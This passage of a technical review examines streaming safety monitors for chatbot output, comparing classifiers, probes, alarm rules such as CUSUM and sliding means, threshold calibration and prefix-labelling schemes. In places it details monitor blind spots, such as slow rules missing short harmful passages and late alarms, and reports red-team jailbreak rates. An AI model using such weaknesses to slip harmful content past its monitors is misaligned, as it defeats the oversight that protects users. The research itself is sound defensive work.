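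Anthropic's earlier safeguards used one classifier for the request and another for the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaces the two with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and answer together. It scores the request first, then the answer in batches of tokens as the chatbot writes it. Caching avoids most of the computation needed to reprocess the request for each batch.

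Testers then looked for methods that could get detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They found 13 in 695,000 queries against the older system (0.0187 per thousand) and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier (0.0089 per thousand). With so few successes, luck could explain the difference. If the two systems were equally robust, the exchange classifier would still do at least this well about a quarter of the time. A later Anthropic system that also used exchange classifiers had 5 in 569,000, almost the same rate, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

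The exchange classifier was also larger than the old answer classifier, and the new system needed about 50% more computation, so some of the improvement may come from model size. Seeing the request could plausibly make detection faster, but Cunningham and colleagues don't report the delay from onset.

A monitor that sees the request can also learn to judge the request instead of the answer. Lenin and colleagues tested an early version of HaloGuard on 332 pairs of answers. The two answers in each pair responded to the same request, but one stayed safe and the other turned harmful partway through. On the harmful answers, the median first alarm came 40 tokens before the harmful content began. Whenever the monitor flagged a safe answer, it also flagged the harmful one in the pair, which suggests that it was judging their shared request.

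### Per-step and sequence-aware robot monitors

Robot monitors can also either judge each step alone or use the steps before it. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* compares its own detector with two versions of an earlier detector, SAFE. SAFE-MLP scores each step separately and adds up the scores. SAFE-LSTM and the new detector use an LSTM, an older and slightly more complex relative of the GRU. The next table shows results for the robot controller π₀ on new tasks. As before, a positive lag means an early alarm.

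| Detector | Lag | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | −0.052 | 0.801 |
| SAFE-LSTM | +0.037 | 0.609 |
| New LSTM detector | +0.052 | 0.892 |

Both recurrent detectors raised alarms earlier, but SAFE-LSTM was much less accurate. On another controller, OpenVLA, SAFE-MLP's lag on new tasks was −0.272, compared with +0.019 for the new detector.

The researchers attribute SAFE-MLP's late alarms to its training, which pushed its running total to rise steadily throughout every failed attempt, regardless of when the failure began. A lack of memory probably isn't the cause, because the running total is a simple memory that doesn't fade. The two SAFE versions also used different training objectives, so the lag figures don't isolate the effect of memory.

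Sequence-aware monitors aren't always more accurate either. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested both SAFE versions on simulated tasks that were absent from training. SAFE-MLP had an AUROC of 0.896, and SAFE-LSTM had 0.859.

Bhardwaj and colleagues' own monitor reads one step at a time, and its only memory is a clock. A linear probe estimates the fraction of the task that remains, and the monitor subtracts the fraction that would remain at that time in a successful attempt of average length. If the arm gets stuck, the estimate stops falling while the clock keeps running. With an average successful attempt of *μ* steps, the gap widens by 1/*μ* per step. If the arm was on schedule when it got stuck, the gap crosses an alarm threshold of *δ* after about *δμ* steps, or 20 steps for *μ* = 100 and *δ* = 0.2. An arm that is slow but not stuck can also trigger the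 alarm.

### Changing memory alone

None of these studies of text, conversation or robot monitors both changes memory alone and reports the delay from onset. Albrethsen and colleagues' window test and Li and colleagues' test of Kelp's memory come close to isolating memory, but report only F1.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* provides some indirect evidence about timing. The researchers trained four versions of their detector with the same inputs and objective, but tuned the learning rate and regularization separately for each. On OpenVLA, balanced accuracy was 0.765 for a network that processes each step alone, 0.804 for a transformer, 0.834 for a GRU and 0.843 for an LSTM.

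They don't report the lag of each version, but they do report time-weighted accuracy, which gives less credit for later alarms. From the definitions of the two measures,

2 × (balanced accuracy − time-weighted accuracy) = recall × average alarm time

where the alarm time is a fraction of the attempt's length. On new tasks, the left side is 0.368 for the per-step network, 0.398 for the GRU and 0.342 for the LSTM. The paper doesn't give recall for these versions. If each caught failures at the same rate as it cleared successes, the average alarm came about 48% of the way through an attempt for the per-step network and the GRU, and 41% for the LSTM. On familiar tasks, the same estimate gives 47%, 49% and 45%. By this rough calculation, memory made the detectors clearly more accurate but not consistently earlier.

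A longer memory isn't necessarily better, even for a recurrent detector. When tuning the LSTM in simulation, the researchers tried context lengths of 1, 4, 8, 16 and the full history, and chose 16. They chose 8 for the real robot.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) varies window length and measures the time to an alarm, but for a different kind of monitor, one that detects a rise in a deployed model's error rate across many inputs. In an image-classification test, shorter windows worked better for abrupt changes and longer ones for gradual changes. The researchers chose a window of 60 as a compromise.

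## Smoothing, thresholds and alarm rules

The same scores can produce very different reaction latencies under different alarm rules. A single threshold triggers the alarm at the first high score, while other rules require more evidence first.

The rules are easiest to compare using log-odds. If a monitor gives a token a probability *p* of being harmful, the log-odds are ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.88 becomes about 2, 0.98 about 4 and 0.02 about −4. Suppose the score *s* is −4 for every harmless token and 4 for every harmful one. The last two columns of the next table show how many harmful tokens each rule needs to raise an alarm at two settings of its threshold *θ*.

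| Rule | Raises the alarm at the first token *t* where | Memory | *θ* = 0 | *θ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | *s*ₜ ≥ *θ* | none | 1 | 1 |
| *k* in total (*k* = 3) | at least *k* scores so far are ≥ *θ* | one count | 3 | 3 |
| *k* in a row (*k* = 3) | the last *k* scores are all ≥ *θ* | one count | 3 | 3 |
| Sliding mean (*M* = 16) | (sum of the last *M* scores) ÷ *M* ≥ *θ* | the last *M* scores | 8 | 12 |
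| Exponential moving average (*α* = 2/17) | *m*ₜ ≥ *θ*, with *m*ₜ = *αs*ₜ + (1 − *α*)*m*ₜ₋₁ | one number | 6 | 12 |
| Cumulative sum, or CUSUM (*H* = 16) | *W*ₜ ≥ *H*, with *W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + *s*ₜ − *θ*) | one number | 4 | 8 |

These numbers are also the lengths of the shortest harmful passages the rules can catch, because the scores drop when a passage ends. Under the "in total" rule, the three tokens can come from separate passages.

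A rule that needs eight harmful tokens acts seven tokens after the onset (the first harmful token), or 0.14 seconds later at 50 tokens a second. This delay is much shorter than the wait for a 128-token chunk. The bigger problem with a slow rule is that it misses short harmful passages entirely.

### The delay after a clean jump

When *n* of the last 16 tokens are harmful, the sliding mean is

(4*n* − 4(16 − *n*)) ÷ 16 = *n*/2 − 4

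It reaches 0 at the eighth harmful token and 2 at the twelfth.

The moving average starts 8 below its new level of 4, and each harmful token shrinks the gap to 15/17 of its previous size. After *n* harmful tokens it is

4 − 8 × (15/17)ⁿ

The moving average reaches 0 when (15/17)ⁿ falls to 1/2, which takes 5.5 tokens, so the alarm comes at the sixth. It reaches 2 when (15/17)ⁿ falls to 1/4, which takes 11.1 tokens, so the alarm comes at the twelfth. The weight 2/17 comes from the usual conversion 2 ÷ (*M* + 1), which gives a moving average about as much smoothing as a window of *M* tokens. However, the moving average rises fastest just after the jump and then slows, so its alarm comes sooner than the window's at low thresholds and later at high ones. At a threshold of 3, the window needs 14 tokens and the moving average needs 17.

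The CUSUM stays at zero during harmless text and then grows by 4 − *θ* per token. It reaches 16 after four tokens if *θ* is 0, and after eight if *θ* is 2.

Smoothing can make a monitor react more slowly to harm when the monitor becomes more confident about harmless text. Suppose the monitor improves and scores harmless tokens at −10 instead of −4. With a threshold of 0, the sliding mean now needs 12 harmful tokens instead of 8, and the moving average needs 11 instead of 6, because both start from a lower value. The CUSUM still needs four because it can't fall below zero, however low the earlier scores were.

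### Counting high scores

Rules that wait for several high scores differ most in how they treat isolated high scores. Suppose each harmless token has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring high. In a 600-token answer, a rule that needs only one high score raises a false alarm 45% of the time. Requiring two high scores in total cuts this to 12%, and requiring two in a row cuts it to 0.06%. In a 6,000-token answer, the two-in-total rule raises a false alarm 98% of the time because its count never resets, while the two-in-a-row rule does so 0.6% of the time.

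Real errors on neighbouring tokens are correlated, because the tokens belong to the same sentence and topic. If a stray high score has a 50% chance of being followed by another, and the overall share of high scores stays the same, the false-alarm rate of the two-in-a-row rule on a 600-token answer rises from 0.06% to about 14%.

Long runs are also slow when the scores on harmful text flicker. If each harmful token scores high with probability *q*, the average number of harmful tokens needed is

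*k* in total: *k* ÷ *q*

*k* in a row: (1 − *qᵏ*) ÷ ((1 − *q*) × *qᵏ*)

If each token independently has probability *q* = 0.8 of scoring above the threshold, an alarm that requires two such tokens in total fires after 2.5 tokens on average, and one that requires two in a row fires after 2.8. When the alarm requires ten such tokens, the averages are 12.5 in total and 42 in a row.

The best alarm rule depends partly on the training labels. In the labels for SCM, the streaming monitor from Li and colleagues, words such as "of" and "the" don't count as harmful. They would break up most runs of harmful tokens, so SCM stops an answer when the total number of harmful tokens reaches *k*. As Li and colleagues raised *k*, precision on harmful answers rose from about 0.84 to 0.98, while recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. About 44% of the answers in their dataset are harmful, so these figures imply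 that the share of benign answers wrongly stopped fell from about 15% to 1.5%, while the share of harmful answers missed rose from about 1% to 9%.

Li and colleagues suggest a small *k* for children's services and a larger one for customer service, where interruptions annoy users. For their main results, they chose the *k* between 1 and 10 that gave the best F1 on validation data. They measured accuracy across these values but not delay. About a third of the words in a harmful answer are labelled harmful, so raising *k* by 1 should delay the stop by roughly three words.

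Qwen's streaming monitor uses the two-in-a-row rule to prevent spurious flags. HaloGuard 2.0, the English monitor from Lenin and colleagues, combines this rule with a higher threshold for single tokens. It stops an answer when one token has a harm probability of at least 0.975 or two in a row each have at least 0.70. The single-token rule is meant to catch short replies that comply at once, such as "Sure. Step 1", and the two-token rule is meant to catch answers that drift gradually into harm. In the example above, a jump to log-odds of 4 would trigger the alarm at the first harmful token. A jump to only 1, a probability of 0.73, would trigger it at the second.

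For this monitor, Lenin and colleagues considered only rules that could stop a reply of one to three tokens. They therefore rejected longer runs and window averages, which score well on benchmarks where the harmful answers are long but can't stop very short ones. Most test sets contain so few very short harmful replies that missing them barely affects F1.

The best alarm settings also depend on the model. Before its second round of training, the same monitor did best with a threshold of 0.91 on a single token or 0.86 on three tokens in a row. Retraining a monitor without resetting its alarm rule can therefore change both its delay and its false alarms.

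### Smoothing the scores of a probe

Probes use little enough compute to run at every token, but one spurious activation can flag a whole answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues averaged a probe's log-odds over 16 tokens during training, so that only consistent evidence of harm would lead to a harmful classification. In live use they replaced this with an exponential moving average, which requires storing one number instead of a buffer of recent scores.

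They then trained the probe without this smoothing, without a loss that gives more weight to the tokens that look most harmful, and without either. They tested these probes on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to extract information about weapons of mass destruction, with each probe set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe with neither the smoothing nor the weighted loss let the most attacks through. Adding either one reduced the number, and using both reduced it the most.

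This experiment provides good evidence that smoothing makes a probe more accurate at a fixed refusal rate. It provides little evidence about speed, because an attack counted as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point in the answer. The researchers also varied how they trained the probes, so the experiment doesn't compare alarm rules on identical scores.

A shorter memory suits short harmful passages. The earlier paper *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) used a moving average of probabilities with a weight of 0.5 and took its highest value as the final score. If the token scores jump from 0 to 1, this average rises to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.94, so it crosses a threshold of 0.9 at the fourth token. A probe that averaged over the whole text did worse than a separate classifier using 0.6% as much compute as the main model,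 because long harmless text diluted the scores from the harmful part. The moving-average probe performed between classifiers using 2% and 9% as much compute as the main model. The study tested users' prompts, not streamed answers, so it shows the effect on accuracy but not on reaction latency.

### CUSUM and the limit on delay

CUSUM comes from factory quality control in the 1950s, where inspectors wanted to notice small, lasting shifts in a production line. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, review the theory. Suppose scores follow a distribution *f*₀ before the onset and *f*₁ after it. In its classical form, CUSUM adds up

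ℓ(*x*) = ln(*f*₁(*x*) ÷ *f*₀(*x*))

and resets to zero whenever the sum would go negative. A score *x* that is more likely under *f*₁ pushes the sum up, and one that is more likely under *f*₀ pushes it down. After the onset, the average step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, a measure of how different the harmful scores are from the normal ones. The expected delay is therefore roughly

delay ≈ *H* ÷ *D*

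Setting *H* to ln *N* keeps false alarms to at most about one per *N* tokens of normal text, so

delay ≈ ln *N* ÷ *D*

As false alarms become very rare, no other rule can have a shorter worst-case average delay, to a first approximation.

Suppose the scores follow bell curves with means of −4 and 4 and a standard deviation of 4. Then *D* is 8² ÷ (2 × 4²) = 2. Allowing one false alarm per 10,000 tokens gives a delay of 9.2 ÷ 2 = 4.6 tokens, and allowing one per million raises it only to 6.9. But if the means are −1 and 1, *D* drops to 0.125, and the delay at one false alarm per 10,000 tokens rises to 74. Poor separation between the scores of harmful and harmless text therefore adds much more delay than making false alarms a hundred times rarer.

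The basic result assumes that *f*₀ and *f*₁ are known and fixed, that the change is sudden and lasting, and that each score is an independent draw. Language-model scores break all these assumptions. Normal scores for a medical answer differ from those for a recipe, harm can come and go, and consecutive scores depend on mostly the same text. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that the result extends to dependent data if the average log-likelihood ratio converges to a constant, but this is a long-run condition, and a useful alarm has to come within a few tokens.

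In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) measured how far detectors fall short of the theoretical minimum delay. The test set had 2,700 generated answers, 943 of them with at least one hallucination, meaning a passage that annotators marked as made up. Itkin estimated *D* at 3.5 from 33 signals per token. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the minimum delay is therefore ln 100 ÷ 3.5 = 1.3 tokens. The best detector, a recurrent network followed by CUSUM, took 11.5 tokens and caught only 24% of the onsets. When Itkin assigned each miss the longest possible delay, the average delays rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

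Much of the gap comes from compressing 33 signals into one score. That score carried only 0.78 of the estimated 3.5 units of evidence per token, which raises the predicted delay to 5.9 tokens, still too low. Neighbouring scores on clean text also had a correlation of 0.94. A version of the formula that allows for this correlation predicts 126 tokens, about ten times too many, because it assumes long-run behaviour that had not set in when the detector raised its alarms.

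The same correlation makes smoothing less effective. Averaging 16 independent scores cuts their standard deviation by 75%. If neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.94 that fades geometrically with distance, averaging 16 of them cuts the standard deviation by only about 14%. A 16-token mean would then add several tokens of delay and remove little noise. Itkin's network already smoothed its own scores, so a probe that scores each token separately may benefit more from averaging.

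Itkin also measured the effects of the score and the alarm rule separately. Replacing a linear per-token classifier with a more flexible one shortened the average delay by 12.9 tokens, and adding CUSUM to the flexible one shortened it by another 4.5 (95% interval 1.8 to 7.1). These averages exclude missed onsets, and the detectors caught different sets of onsets. The flexible classifier without CUSUM caught 40%, compared with 24% for the recurrent detector, so the recurrent detector may seem faster partly because it missed harder cases. Still, the results suggest that a developer who wants faster alarms should improve the scores before refining the rule.

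CUSUM also works across the turns of a conversation. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) converts each turn's risk to log-odds, subtracts the average for harmless conversations, and keeps a running sum of the results, which it resets to zero whenever the sum goes negative. When the sum is high but still below the alarm level, the monitor simulates hostile and harmless continuations and compares them. It raised its alarm on average 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the chatbot first gave a harmful answer, and wrongly flagged 6.6% to 8.0% of harmless conversations. In the paper's tests, the simulation accounted for most of the early warning, while CUSUM mainly reduced false alarms.

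A CUSUM also estimates when the problem began, because the sum starts climbing from its last reset. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses this to locate where an attacker's added text begins in a prompt. In the running example, the sum would last equal zero at token 200, so a service could withdraw the answer from token 201 onward and leave the harmless part on the screen.

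### Setting a threshold for a whole answer

A false-alarm rate per token can seem much stricter than it is. Itkin used a rate of one per 100 tokens on answers of about 120 tokens. If the alarms were independent, about 70% of clean answers would trigger at least one. Keeping false alarms to 1% of clean answers would require a rate of about one per 12,000 tokens, which would double the delay according to the CUSUM formula.

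Developers can't rely on the formula to set the threshold either. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026), which uses a CUSUM to catch models stuck in repetition, notes that the resets and the dependence on earlier text void the formal guarantee of the method it builds on. Developers have to measure the false-alarm rate on real sequences.

Schirmer and colleagues do this with whole answers. For a single threshold, the procedure is:

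1. Collect *n* safe answers from the traffic the monitor will face, and score each one to the end.
2. Record the highest harm score in each. The monitor wrongly stops an answer exactly when this score crosses the threshold.
3. Choose the lowest threshold at which (false alarms + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) is no more than the target rate *ε*.

With 1,000 safe answers and a target of 5%, a threshold qualifies if it wrongly stops at most 49 of them. With fewer than 19 answers, no threshold qualifies. Correlation between tokens doesn't matter, because the procedure treats each answer as one unit. The procedure also works for the other rules if the developer records each answer's highest moving average or CUSUM value instead of its highest score.

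The guarantee is that the false-alarm rate on new safe answers will be at most *ε* on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can still produce a threshold that is too low. A stricter version keeps the rate below *ε* for all but a chosen fraction of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration answers, a 5% target and 90% confidence, an exact binomial bound would allow 40 false alarms instead of 49, and the bound Schirmer and colleagues use is slightly stricter.

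Both versions require new answers to resemble the calibration answers. If users start asking more medical questions, or the chatbot starts writing longer answers, which have more chances for a high score, the false-alarm rate can exceed the target. Lenin and colleagues found that separate thresholds for each benchmark would have raised their average F1 by about three points, but they used one rule throughout because operators can't know in advance which kind of traffic a live monitor will receive.

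Schirmer and colleagues compared these thresholds with two versions of e-valuator, the more elaborate test mentioned earlier. At each step, e-valuator estimates how many times more likely the scores so far are in an unsafe sequence than in a safe one. One version raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1 ÷ *ε*, or 20 for a 5% target. If the ratios were exact, at most 5% of safe sequences would ever reach 20, however long they ran. But e-valuator has to learn the ratios from data, and this version exceeded its target false-alarm rates of 5% and 10% on maths solutions written by Mistral-7B. The other version sets its threshold from the highest ratios in held-out safe sequences, much as the simple method does with scores.

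The simple thresholds flagged wrong maths solutions about halfway through, while e-valuator caught more of them, but later. On harmful text, the quality of the scores mattered more than the alarm rule. On the dataset for which Li and colleagues had trained SCM, the monitors used SCM's scores and caught nearly all the harmful answers. On conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot, they used scores from the general-purpose monitor Llama Guard and caught less than 80%.

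Schirmer and colleagues also tried using the chatbot's own confidence in its words as the score, which takes almost no extra computation. On Mistral's maths solutions, with a false-alarm target of 30%, switching to this score reduced the share of wrong solutions caught from more than 90% to about 50%.

The guarantee limits only false alarms, so a monitor can meet it and still react late or miss most of the harm. A developer can use the same method on unsafe answers to limit misses instead, but then nothing limits false alarms. The threshold also stays the same throughout the answer, even if harmless openings tend to score higher than harmless endings.

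Tightening the limit on false alarms can make detection much slower. Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026), in *Run One, Get Two*, set three streaming monitors to flag at most 5%, and then at most 1%, of 1,703 safe answers. They measured detection on Qwen's 813 unsafe answers.

| Monitor | Caught at 5% | Median delay at 5% | Caught at 1% | Median delay at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToRA, their own | 83.6% | 5 tokens | 59.5% | 8.3 tokens |
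| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 84.7% | 7 tokens | 61.0% | 17 tokens |
| SingProbe | 71.8% | 7 tokens | 48.5% | 12 tokens |

All three monitors missed far more harmful answers at the stricter setting, and their median delays rose by 66% to 143%. ToRA and Qwen3Guard-Stream caught similar shares of the harmful answers, but ToRA was faster at both settings. The alarm rules may account for some of the difference in speed, because ToRA stops at the first high score and Qwen3Guard-Stream waits for two in a row.

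## Training a monitor to judge unfinished output

Safety datasets usually give one label per finished answer, but a streaming monitor needs a training target for every prefix, so its developers have to derive hundreds of labels from one. How they do this affects the scores the monitor gives partway through an answer, and therefore when the alarm comes, even if the architecture and the alarm rule stay the same.

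### One opening, two endings

Suppose two 600-token answers to the same request share their first 200 tokens, which give an overview and a caution. From token 201, answer A gives a dangerous procedure, while answer B explains how to stay safe. Annotators label A harmful and B harmless.

The simplest approach copies each answer's final label to all of its prefixes. Token 100 then has the label 1 in A and 0 in B, although the text up to that point is identical. Developers usually train monitors to minimise cross-entropy, which for a label *y* and a score *p* is

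−*y* ln *p* − (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)

If *a* harmful answers and *b* harmless ones share an opening, the total loss on that opening is lowest when the monitor's score is *p* = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). With one of each, the monitor learns to score the whole opening at 0.5.

Cunningham and colleagues treat that score as a mistake because nothing in the opening is harmful. But the score is also an accurate forecast, since half of the training answers that began this way became harmful. A monitor meant to detect when harm begins should score the opening near 0, while one meant to forecast harm should output the probability that harm will follow.

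Copied labels are crude even as forecasts. Few datasets contain several answers with the same opening, so most prefixes get a single label of 0 or 1. Kavumba and colleagues point out that openings as generic as "The" or "This" then count as harmful whenever the answer turns harmful later. Training sets also contain a much larger share of harmful answers than live traffic does, which raises the scores of ordinary openings. A monitor trained this way can still be usable. Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers, which Kavumba and colleagues say were trained on copied labels, refused 0.38% of production traffic.

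A developer could instead train only on the last token, where the final label is certainly correct. In their paper on Kelp, the recurrent monitor that reads a chatbot's activations, Li and colleagues warn that this encourages late alarms and leaves the earlier scores unconstrained. They train the score at the end of the answer to match its label, and they also assume that an answer can turn from harmless to harmful but not back. This assumption fixes the order of the two stages but not where the change happens.

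Other monitors use more specific targets. The next table applies four of them to answer A.

| Monitor | Target for the shared opening | Target from token 201 | Where the alarm should come |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCM | 0 | 1 for content words, 0 for the rest | After *k* harmful content words |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ probe | 1, but with almost no weight while the score is low | 1, with most weight on the highest scores | Somewhere in the harmful part |
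| Qwen3Guard-Stream, HaloGuard 2.0 | 0 | 1 | At token 201 |
| StreamGuard | The average harm of sampled continuations | The same average, now close to 1 | Possibly before token 201 |

### Token labels tied to the final verdict

SCM's word labels remove the conflict between A and B, because the opening has the label 0 in both. But a monitor trained only on word labels may learn little about where an answer is heading. Li and colleagues therefore combine three losses:

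*L* = *α* × *L*(token) + (1 − *α*) × *L*(answer) + *β* × *L*(logic)

*L*(token) is the cross-entropy on the word labels, and *L*(answer) is the cross-entropy on a verdict for the whole answer, computed at its last token. *α* and *β* set the balance between them and the third loss, which links the two kinds of prediction:

*L*(logic) = −ln(1 − *c* + *c* × *m*)

Here *c* is the predicted probability that the whole answer is harmful, and *m* is the highest token score. If *c* is 0.9, the loss is 1.66 when *m* is 0.1 and 0.09 when *m* is 0.9. The loss therefore pushes the monitor to give at least one token in a harmful answer a high score.

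Li and colleagues also want every token in a harmless answer to score low, but this formula does little to lower those scores. With *c* at 0.1 and *m* at 0.9, the loss is just 0.01. Only the word labels keep the scores low. The results fit this explanation. In the 7B version, adding the logic loss raised the share of harmful answers caught from 92.4% to 97.2%, and the share of benign answers wrongly stopped from 0.7% to 2.3%. Both shares also rose in the 0.5B version, but the 1.5B version caught more harmful answers and wrongly stopped fewer benign ones.

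The logic loss doesn't specify which token should score high, so a high score in the opening satisfies it just as well as one at token 201. SCM also picks up cues that come before the harm. In an example from Li and colleagues, an answer first calls poaching illegal and then continues "However, for those who are determined". The monitor responds to "However", before the answer has given any instructions. It learned to anticipate harm to some degree without an explicit forecasting target.

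### A loss weighted toward the most suspicious tokens

The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* trains on the final label at every position, but the positions don't count equally. If *z*ₜ is the smoothed log-odds of harm at token *t*, Cunningham and colleagues minimise

*L* = Σ *w*ₜ × cross-entropy(*y*, σ(*z*ₜ)), where *w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ ÷ *τ*) ÷ Σₛ exp(*z*ₛ ÷ *τ*)

The weights sum to 1 across the answer, and the highest scores get most of the weight. A smaller *τ* concentrates the weight further. The researchers used *τ* = 1.

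Suppose the probe assigns log-odds of −4 to each token in the opening of answer A and 4 to each token in the harmful part. Each harmful token then has *e*⁸, or about 2,981, times the weight of an opening token. The 200 opening tokens together have 0.02% of the weight, compared with 33% if all tokens counted equally. Scoring the opening as harmless therefore adds almost nothing to the loss, even though the opening tokens are labeled 1.

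The same weighting heavily penalizes a confident false alarm. If one position in the harmless answer B has a log-odds of 4 and the other 599 have −4, that position gets 83% of the weight. It adds 3.3 to the loss, about 500 times what it would add under equal weighting. This penalty suits a service that stops the whole answer after one alarm.

However, the loss penalizes a slow reaction only slightly. Suppose the probe scores answer A at −4 until the last 16 tokens, then jumps to 4. The alarm comes 384 tokens after the onset, but the loss is only 0.07, compared with 0.02 for a probe that jumps at token 201. Any quick reaction would have to come from the smoothness of what the probe learns, since evidence that counts as harmful at token 590 probably also counts at token 210. As noted earlier, the researchers' tests wouldn't reveal a late alarm.

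### Labels that switch at the onset

Qwen3Guard-Stream and HaloGuard 2.0 train on labels that are 0 before the onset of harmful content and 1 from the onset onward. These labels directly reward a monitor for changing its score at the right token, but someone has to find that token in every harmful training answer.

Lenin and colleagues describe how the developers of Qwen3Guard-Stream located the onset of unsafe content in an answer. Language models continued the answer from each prefix, and Qwen3Guard-Gen judged the results. The onset is the earliest prefix from which most continuations are unsafe, provided that another language model, judging only the text so far, confirms it. This check should keep an innocent prefix from being labeled harmful just because a chatbot may go on to produce harm from it.

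HaloGuard's first training set used a more direct method. A language model quoted the first passage that made an answer unsafe, and a program located the quotation in the text. If two of these models disagreed, Lenin and colleagues left the answer out of the loss. Yu and colleagues avoid part of the problem by labelling sentences, because they argue that single tokens carry too little meaning for stable verdicts.

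HaloGuard also gives extra weight to tokens near the onset:

*L* = Σ *w*ₜ × cross-entropy(*y*ₜ, *p*ₜ) ÷ Σ *w*ₜ

The weight *w*ₜ is *λ* within 16 tokens of the onset and 1 elsewhere. With *λ* = 5, the 33 tokens around token 201 account for 23% of the loss weight in answer A, compared with 5.5% under equal weighting. The extra weight applies only to answers that begin harmlessly. These made up 3,122 of the 144,721 unsafe answers in the first training set, or 2.2%, so the monitor had very few examples of a change from harmless to harmful to learn from.

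### Forecasting harm from sampled continuations

Kavumba and colleagues built StreamGuard, the forecasting monitor introduced earlier, to predict where an answer is heading. For a request *x* and a prefix of *t* tokens, the ideal target is

*V*(*x*, prefix) = expected harm of the finished answer, given *x* and the prefix

They estimate it by letting language models finish the answer *M* times and averaging the harm scores:

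*v*ₜ = (harm₁ + harm₂ + … + harm*ᴍ*) ÷ *M*

The main version uses 16 continuations, four each from two sizes of Llama 3 and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Qwen3Guard scores each result. If 4 of the 16 continuations from token 100 are fully harmful and the rest are harmless, the target is 0.25 in both A and B. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the monitor's score and this target. At the last token, the target is the answer's actual label.

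Given the partial output "To build a bomb, first you must", an onset detector should give a low score because the text contains no instructions yet. StreamGuard should give a high score if most continuations would contain those instructions.

Averaging the labels of several continuations gives a much less noisy target than copying the label of a single finished answer. If the true chance of harm is 0.25, a single label of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of 0.43, compared with 0.11 for the average of 16 independent labels. Averaging requires generating a lot of text, however. At 16 continuations per target, a target at every token of a 600-token answer would take 9,600 continuations. The monitor does about as well with targets at roughly every eighth token, which would take about 1,200.

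On Qwen's 813 unsafe answers, StreamGuard-8B acted on time in 92.6% of cases and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B acted on time in 89.9% and missed 7.9%. Almost all of StreamGuard's gain comes from catching more answers, although Kavumba and colleagues credit forecasting with earlier intervention. About 97% of StreamGuard's alarms and 98% of Qwen3Guard-Stream's were on time. Forecasting also had little room to help in this test, because nearly all of these answers turn harmful in the first sentence.

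The two monitors also have different base models and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the training target. A better test compares versions of StreamGuard that differ only in how the researchers turned the continuations into a training target. The last column shows false alarms on the safe answers in XSTest.

| Target | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
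| Harm of the worst continuation | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Average harm | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Harm of the mildest continuation | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| Average harm, Llama 3 8B only | 93.8% | 1.6% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Average harm, Qwen2.5 7B only | 85.9% | 6.3% | 7.8% | 4.4% |

When the training target is the mildest continuation, a prefix gets a high score only if every sampled ending is harmful. The monitor then behaves more like an onset detector, and its share of late alarms is more than three times that of the average-harm version. Both versions use the same architecture and alarm rule, so the table is good evidence that the training target can change the timing of alarms. The table doesn't show how much of the difference would remain at equal false-alarm rates. A lower threshold might make the mildest-continuation version react sooner but lose some of its advantage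 on safe answers.

### The cost of acting on a forecast

Even when a forecaster's scores are exactly right, it stops some answers that would have stayed harmless. Of the prefixes correctly scored at 0.7, 30% lead to harmless answers, so a service that stops all of them cuts off three harmless answers for every seven harmful ones it prevents. An onset detector can also stop harmless answers, but only by mistake.

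The forecast also describes the models that wrote the continuations, which may behave differently from the chatbot in use. Suppose 12 of 16 sampled continuations are harmful, but the chatbot would produce harmful output from that prefix only 3 times in 16. The monitor learns a score of 0.75, and 81% of the stops at that prefix are unnecessary. The last two rows of the table show that the choice of continuation model matters. StreamGuard acted on time 7.9 points more often with continuations from Llama 3 8B alone than with those from Qwen2.5 7B alone, and it raised slightly more false alarms.

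In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open models and used a language model to judge whether each answer complied with a malicious request. At least one model gave a harmful answer to 509 of the prompts. Of these, 159 drew a harmful answer from only one model, and 18 from all seven. Because chatbots differ this much, a developer who wants accurate forecasts for one chatbot should sample continuations from that chatbot.

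A monitor can often wait for more text instead of forecasting, with little added exposure for the user. If ten more tokens would show which way an answer is going, waiting exposes the user to at most ten more tokens, or to no extra tokens if the service already holds back a buffer longer than that. Forecasts are most useful when text goes straight to the screen or when even a short harmful passage does serious damage.

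*FreoStream* uses predictions for the opposite purpose, to cancel alarms. An ordinary streaming monitor scores each token. When it flags one, a second version of the same model summarizes how the answer will probably continue, reasons about the whole, and gives its own verdict. The service stops the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe". In an example from the paper, a monitor might stop an answer about preventing overdoses at the words "how to overdose", but the predicted continuation would show that the answer is safe.

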